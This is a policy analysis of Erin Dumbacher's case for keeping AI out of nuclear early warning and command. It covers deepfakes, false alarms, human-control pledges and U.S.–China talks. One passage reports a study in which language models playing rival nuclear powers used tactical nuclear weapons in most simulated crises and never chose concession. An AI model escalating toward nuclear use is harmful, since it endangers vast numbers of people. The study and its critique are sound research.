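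The objection is weaker against Dumbacher's other cases. Missile warning sensors cannot show whether troops in an exercise are about to attack an ally, and they would not detect a dirty bomb. Deepfakes seem more likely to start a crisis, or make one worse, than to imitate a full nuclear attack.

*Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) argues for institutional defenses against deepfakes over digital ones. Dumbacher also wants intelligence agencies to do more checking, but points out that policymakers may trust what they see on their own devices more than an intelligence assessment. If so, an agency could correctly identify a fake and still fail to convince the president.

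### When a deepfake precedes a false alarm

The two dangers are worse together. Suppose a fake video of a foreign leader announcing strikes spreads during a tense week, and warning software then wrongly reports a launch. Officials who search for context find the video on dozens of accounts and news sites. These look like many sources confirming the launch, although every copy comes from the same fake.

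In the earlier calculation, it took two independent alarms to raise the estimated chance of an attack to 50 percent. If the fake video persuades officials that the chance before any alarm is one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a single alarm raises their estimate to the same level. Because the video is fake, the true chance after that alarm is still about 0.1 percent.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that current systems could also swamp decision-makers with information, amplify people's cognitive blind spots and speed up escalation.

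The danger depends heavily on how much time a leader has. Launch on warning may leave a president only minutes, but the Arms Control Association points out that in other situations leaders could deliberate for days or weeks. With a few days, analysts could probably trace a video to its source and engineers could look for the fault in the software. Dumbacher's argument is most persuasive when a president believes waiting would mean losing the land-based missiles.

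### Would anyone trust AI that far?

Horowitz doubts that militaries would be so careless. They want their weapons to work, they test them strictly, and they dislike giving up control. AI is hard to validate, which is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the U.S. military. Like FORGE's supporters, he thinks faster detection could give leaders more time, and he notes that tired or poorly trained people make mistakes too.

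He expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate after a first strike. That should make the United States one of the more cautious nuclear powers. A country that feared losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack would have more reason to rush.

Much of this is compatible with Dumbacher's argument. She assumes only that software could mislead the people working in early warning, not that the Pentagon will remove them. Testing would help, but the missing data also limits testing. Horowitz's point about time is harder to answer, because AI that reliably detected launches sooner could reduce the pressure that makes false alarms so dangerous. Dumbacher's article gives little weight to that benefit.

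Singer argues that political leaders would never let a machine decide on nuclear war, or follow its advice against their own judgment, because they are too sure of themselves and voters would punish them for suggesting it. Authoritarian leaders would be even less willing to share the power. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

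Singer is criticizing research that has AI play the leader, such as Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Singer writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time, but Payne gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, which includes alerts and threats. Actual use of tactical nuclear weapons ranged from 64 percent of games for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model ever chose to make a concession, even when losing.

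These results are alarming if a government plans to let a model command its forces or to rely on one for advice. They have little bearing on Dumbacher's argument, in which AI never recommends a strike. A president who would refuse to take orders from a machine might still trust a general who says that missiles are on the way, without knowing that the general's information came from AI. A convincing deepfake does not look like advice from a machine either. Confidence in one's own judgment does not protect against such deception and could make things worse.

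Singer agrees with Dumbacher that there is no data from nuclear wars to train AI on, that AI systems hallucinate, that deepfakes have misled the leaders of nuclear powers, and that people decide badly when they have little time. They disagree about what to do first. Singer dismisses efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as "purely symbolic" and would focus on hypersonic missiles, which maneuver around sensors and could cut a leader's decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. Limits on those missiles would also help with the problem Dumbacher describes, because they would preserve time to question an alarm or expose a fake.

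## Which nuclear tasks would she keep in human hands, and what policies does she propose?

Dumbacher would keep AI out of nuclear early warning and nuclear command and control. In December 2025 she called both areas "off-limits" because the risks of hallucination and spoofing there outweigh what AI could offer. Elsewhere in the nuclear system, she would allow AI and automation for cybersecurity, business processes and analytics, and simple tasks such as turning on backup power.

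### From an open question to a ban

Five years earlier she had been less strict. The third recommendation in her 2020 report with Stoutland assumed that machines would process warning data and included the question of when a person should verify the processed data. They wanted thresholds and independent tests, and a warning system that passed could have gone into service.

She doesn't explain the change, but by 2025 chatbots had made hallucination a familiar problem, and the government was adopting AI faster. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan to use AI "aggressively" across the Pentagon, and the Pentagon asked Congress for money to add new technologies to NC3. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees.

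On cybersecurity, by contrast, she became more permissive. The 2020 report ranked machine learning for defending nuclear networks among the riskier uses, close to early warning. Her 2025 list of permitted uses includes cybersecurity, but she gives no reason. The old worry still applies, because software that wrongly reported an intruder in a command network could persuade officials that an enemy was preparing to strike.

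The ban on AI in early warning is also less complete than it sounds. Dumbacher writes that efforts to confirm a launch from satellite or radar data "should remain only partially automated", and that AI tools for combining data should not replace the operators who report incoming missiles. A complete ban would rule out such tools even as aids to those operators. She may mean that conventional software can stay while machine learning cannot, since warning systems already use some automation. But she never makes that distinction, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover the machine learning planned for FORGE.

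Intelligence work raises a similar difficulty. She thinks AI could help compare daily pictures of bombers parked at an airfield, and she approves of AI translation. In a crisis, officials would look at those airfields and at foreign leaders' statements to decide whether a missile warning was real. AI tools adopted for routine work would then help confirm an attack, even though nobody had installed them in the early warning system.

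The ban may not be permanent either. She writes that humans must control early warning "until engineers can prevent" hallucination and spoofing, but she does not say what test would show they can. Her comparison with drones doesn't supply one. She says the Pentagon requires "meaningful human control" of autonomous drones and should hold nuclear warning to a higher standard, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is open to broad interpretation.

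### Why a human final decision is not enough

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued matching statements that, in the wording Dumbacher quotes, "there should be human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Council on Foreign Relations says she drafted the American statement. The promise addresses a fear Ford (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, that leaders might let a machine judge whether to start a nuclear war.

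The sentence covers only the decision and sets no limit on AI in the sensors, analysis or briefing that come before it. A president could keep the promise and still launch nuclear weapons because of a false warning from software. The sentence also doesn't define "control" or provide a way to verify compliance.

Written American policy already went somewhat further. The Biden administration's October 2022 nuclear policy statement promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Dumbacher mentions only the decisions. "Informing" covers the stage she worries about, but the policy still allows a person to approve a machine's reading without being able to check it.

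Others share this view. NTI concluded in 2025 that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient. Kimball (2026) says so outright in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, and adds that an algorithm could give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that omits the less violent options, a danger Dumbacher does not discuss. On a July 2026 Lawfare podcast, a speaker who had interviewed several former heads of Strategic Command said they all insisted on a human in the loop. The speaker thought this missed the issue because AI was already spreading into threat identification and decision support.

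### Her proposals

Most of Dumbacher's proposals concern the quality of information. The last two would change the president's powers, and she says only that policymakers "might" adopt them.

| Proposal | Who would act | Failure it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track and label AI-derived or synthetic intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Officials take machine output for an established fact |
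| Train people to check what they cannot immediately verify | Intelligence agencies, policymakers and their staffs | Deference to AI; belief in deepfakes |
| Use only verified, unaltered data in emergency conferences | Military and civilian participants | A false report reaches the president |
| Pledge that only humans will decide on nuclear use | All nuclear-armed states | A machine launches weapons |
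| Open a Washington–Beijing hotline | The U.S. and Chinese governments | One side misreads a test, an exercise or a fake |
| Consult congressional leaders before a first strike | Congress and the president | One person acts on bad information |
| Set aside time to validate intelligence | Congress and the president | A false alarm leads to a rushed order |

Labeling is the easiest proposal to adopt, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already discloses when a report's content is machine-generated. A label would show where a claim came from but not whether it was true. Each summary on the way to the president would have to include the label, and labels would be of little use to officials once most intelligence involved some AI.

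The rule about verified data is much harder to apply. The first satellite alarm is unverified by nature, and the emergency conference exists partly to verify it. If officers withheld the alarm until radar confirmed it, they would lose about 10 of the 30 minutes. Sensor data also needs processing before anyone can read it, so very little of it is strictly "unaltered". A workable, looser rule would require each speaker to say what had been checked, who had checked it, and whether AI had been involved.

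Consultation with Congress would not cover the case that worries her most, in which a president believes that missiles are already on the way. The consultation applies to a first strike, and that president would think he or she was retaliating. It would help more if a deepfake had convinced the president that China was attacking an ally, or that an enemy was responsible for a dirty bomb, but the congressional leaders might have seen the same video and believed it.

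Dumbacher overstates the case when she writes that Washington has a hotline with Moscow and none with Beijing. The U.S. and Chinese militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but China does not always answer. Its defense minister declined a call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A new line would need some understanding that both sides will answer it.

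### Accuracy before speed

Dumbacher's proposal with the largest consequences is a validation period, but she doesn't say how long it should last. The roughly 20 minutes between radar confirmation and impact must also cover the briefing and the sending of orders, so the president would have only minutes to decide. Even a five-minute validation period would use up much of that time and might not be enough to trace a software fault. An hour-long period would end launch on warning in practice, a change she never explicitly proposes.

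Her premise is that the United States can wait before launching because it has "capable second-strike options", chiefly submarines that would survive an attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that launching on a false alarm would be 100 times as bad as the extra harm from waiting during a real attack. The president should then launch only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds 100/101, or about 99 percent. In the earlier example, even two independent alarms raised that chance to only about 50 percent.

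The result depends on how much harm waiting would do. If only the land-based missiles could be lost, the harm is limited, since launching them would not stop the incoming warheads. If a first strike could also kill the president and cut communications with the submarines, waiting does far more harm. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold falls to about 91 percent. Surviving submarines are no use if nobody can send them an order, and Dumbacher's 2020 report warned that digital upgrades could make those communications easier to attack. Her case for patience therefore depends on fixing the problems described in that report.

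Delay could also weaken deterrence. An enemy who knew that the president had to wait or find congressional leaders first might see a better chance of destroying the silos and the leadership together. The submarines should deter an enemy who fears any retaliation at all, but they are less likely to deter one who thinks it can stop the launch order from going out. Dumbacher does not address this objection.

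Dumbacher wants every nuclear-armed state to keep humans in control of early warning, but her premise is harder to apply to the countries with vulnerable arsenals that Horowitz expects to take more risks with AI.

### The case for AI in early warning

The strongest reason to use AI in nuclear command and control is that existing systems make mistakes too. The false alarm that Petrov rejected in 1983 came from a system without machine learning. *Risky Business*, published by Dumbacher's former employer, NTI, lists early warning and analysis of an attack's size and targets among the areas where AI could bring benefits.

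Those benefits could be large. If AI cut the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent and still caught as many real attacks, the chance that a single alarm signaled a real attack would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. With two independent alarms, it would rise from 50 percent to 99 percent. Officers could dismiss more false alarms and have better grounds for believing a real one. Faster processing might also give them more time to examine a warning.

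Dumbacher replies that nobody could establish such an improvement, because there is no data from real attacks and the software cannot show how it reached a result. This is a good argument against using AI to decide whether an attack is under way, but a weaker one against using it for narrower jobs, such as telling a rocket plume from sunlight on clouds, where engineers have years of records to test against. Banning both uses gives up some accuracy that she would presumably want. She says the risks outweigh the benefits but makes no comparison with the present system's error rate.

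In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the conservative Heritage Foundation agrees that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. But Peters wants the Pentagon to use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. In peacetime, with weeks to debate the results, this would resemble the analysis Dumbacher permits. In a crisis, it would give the president's advisers a model's assessment of the enemy's intentions, whereas Dumbacher wants humans to judge "the actions, intent, and aims of an adversary."

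### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments had adopted parts of this agenda, mostly those about final decisions and communication. None of these steps can be traced to Dumbacher's article.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 had already made it U.S. policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on December 18, 2025, 11 days before her article appeared. The Arms Control Association reported that that act made various changes to the law on nuclear forces.

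She asked the administration to use its new National Defense Strategy to reaffirm human control over launches. Writing later about the strategy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), she quotes its call for nuclear forces to "modernize and adapt" but doesn't mention any such pledge.

Accounts of the Pentagon's plans differ. In June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in *War on the Rocks* that the department was adding AI to NC3 cybersecurity but concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is fairly close to what Dumbacher would permit, except that the military had also used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. Kimball says the U.S., Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to nuclear command and control. Both accounts could be right, since even a small share of a very large AI effort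 might change what warning officers see.

Talks with China moved further than Dumbacher might have expected. In September 2026, the U.S. and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which is closer to the hotline she wants. However, the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*.

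Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers much more than the Biden-Xi statements, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

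A pledge by all nuclear-armed states remained unattainable. In September, Kimball could cite only a growing international consensus that machines must not replace human judgment in a launch decision. Kimball's proposals go further than Dumbacher's and include regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, automated "firebreaks" to block escalation by AI, and a move away from prompt retaliation.

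Dumbacher's *Nukes Without Limits* links the risk of false warnings to the end of New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian nuclear forces. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, ending the two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. If an early warning satellite now goes blind, she writes, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way. She wants a new agreement to restore that promise, expand the exchange of data and create a standing body to settle disputes. The article does not discuss AI, so it does not address her ban.
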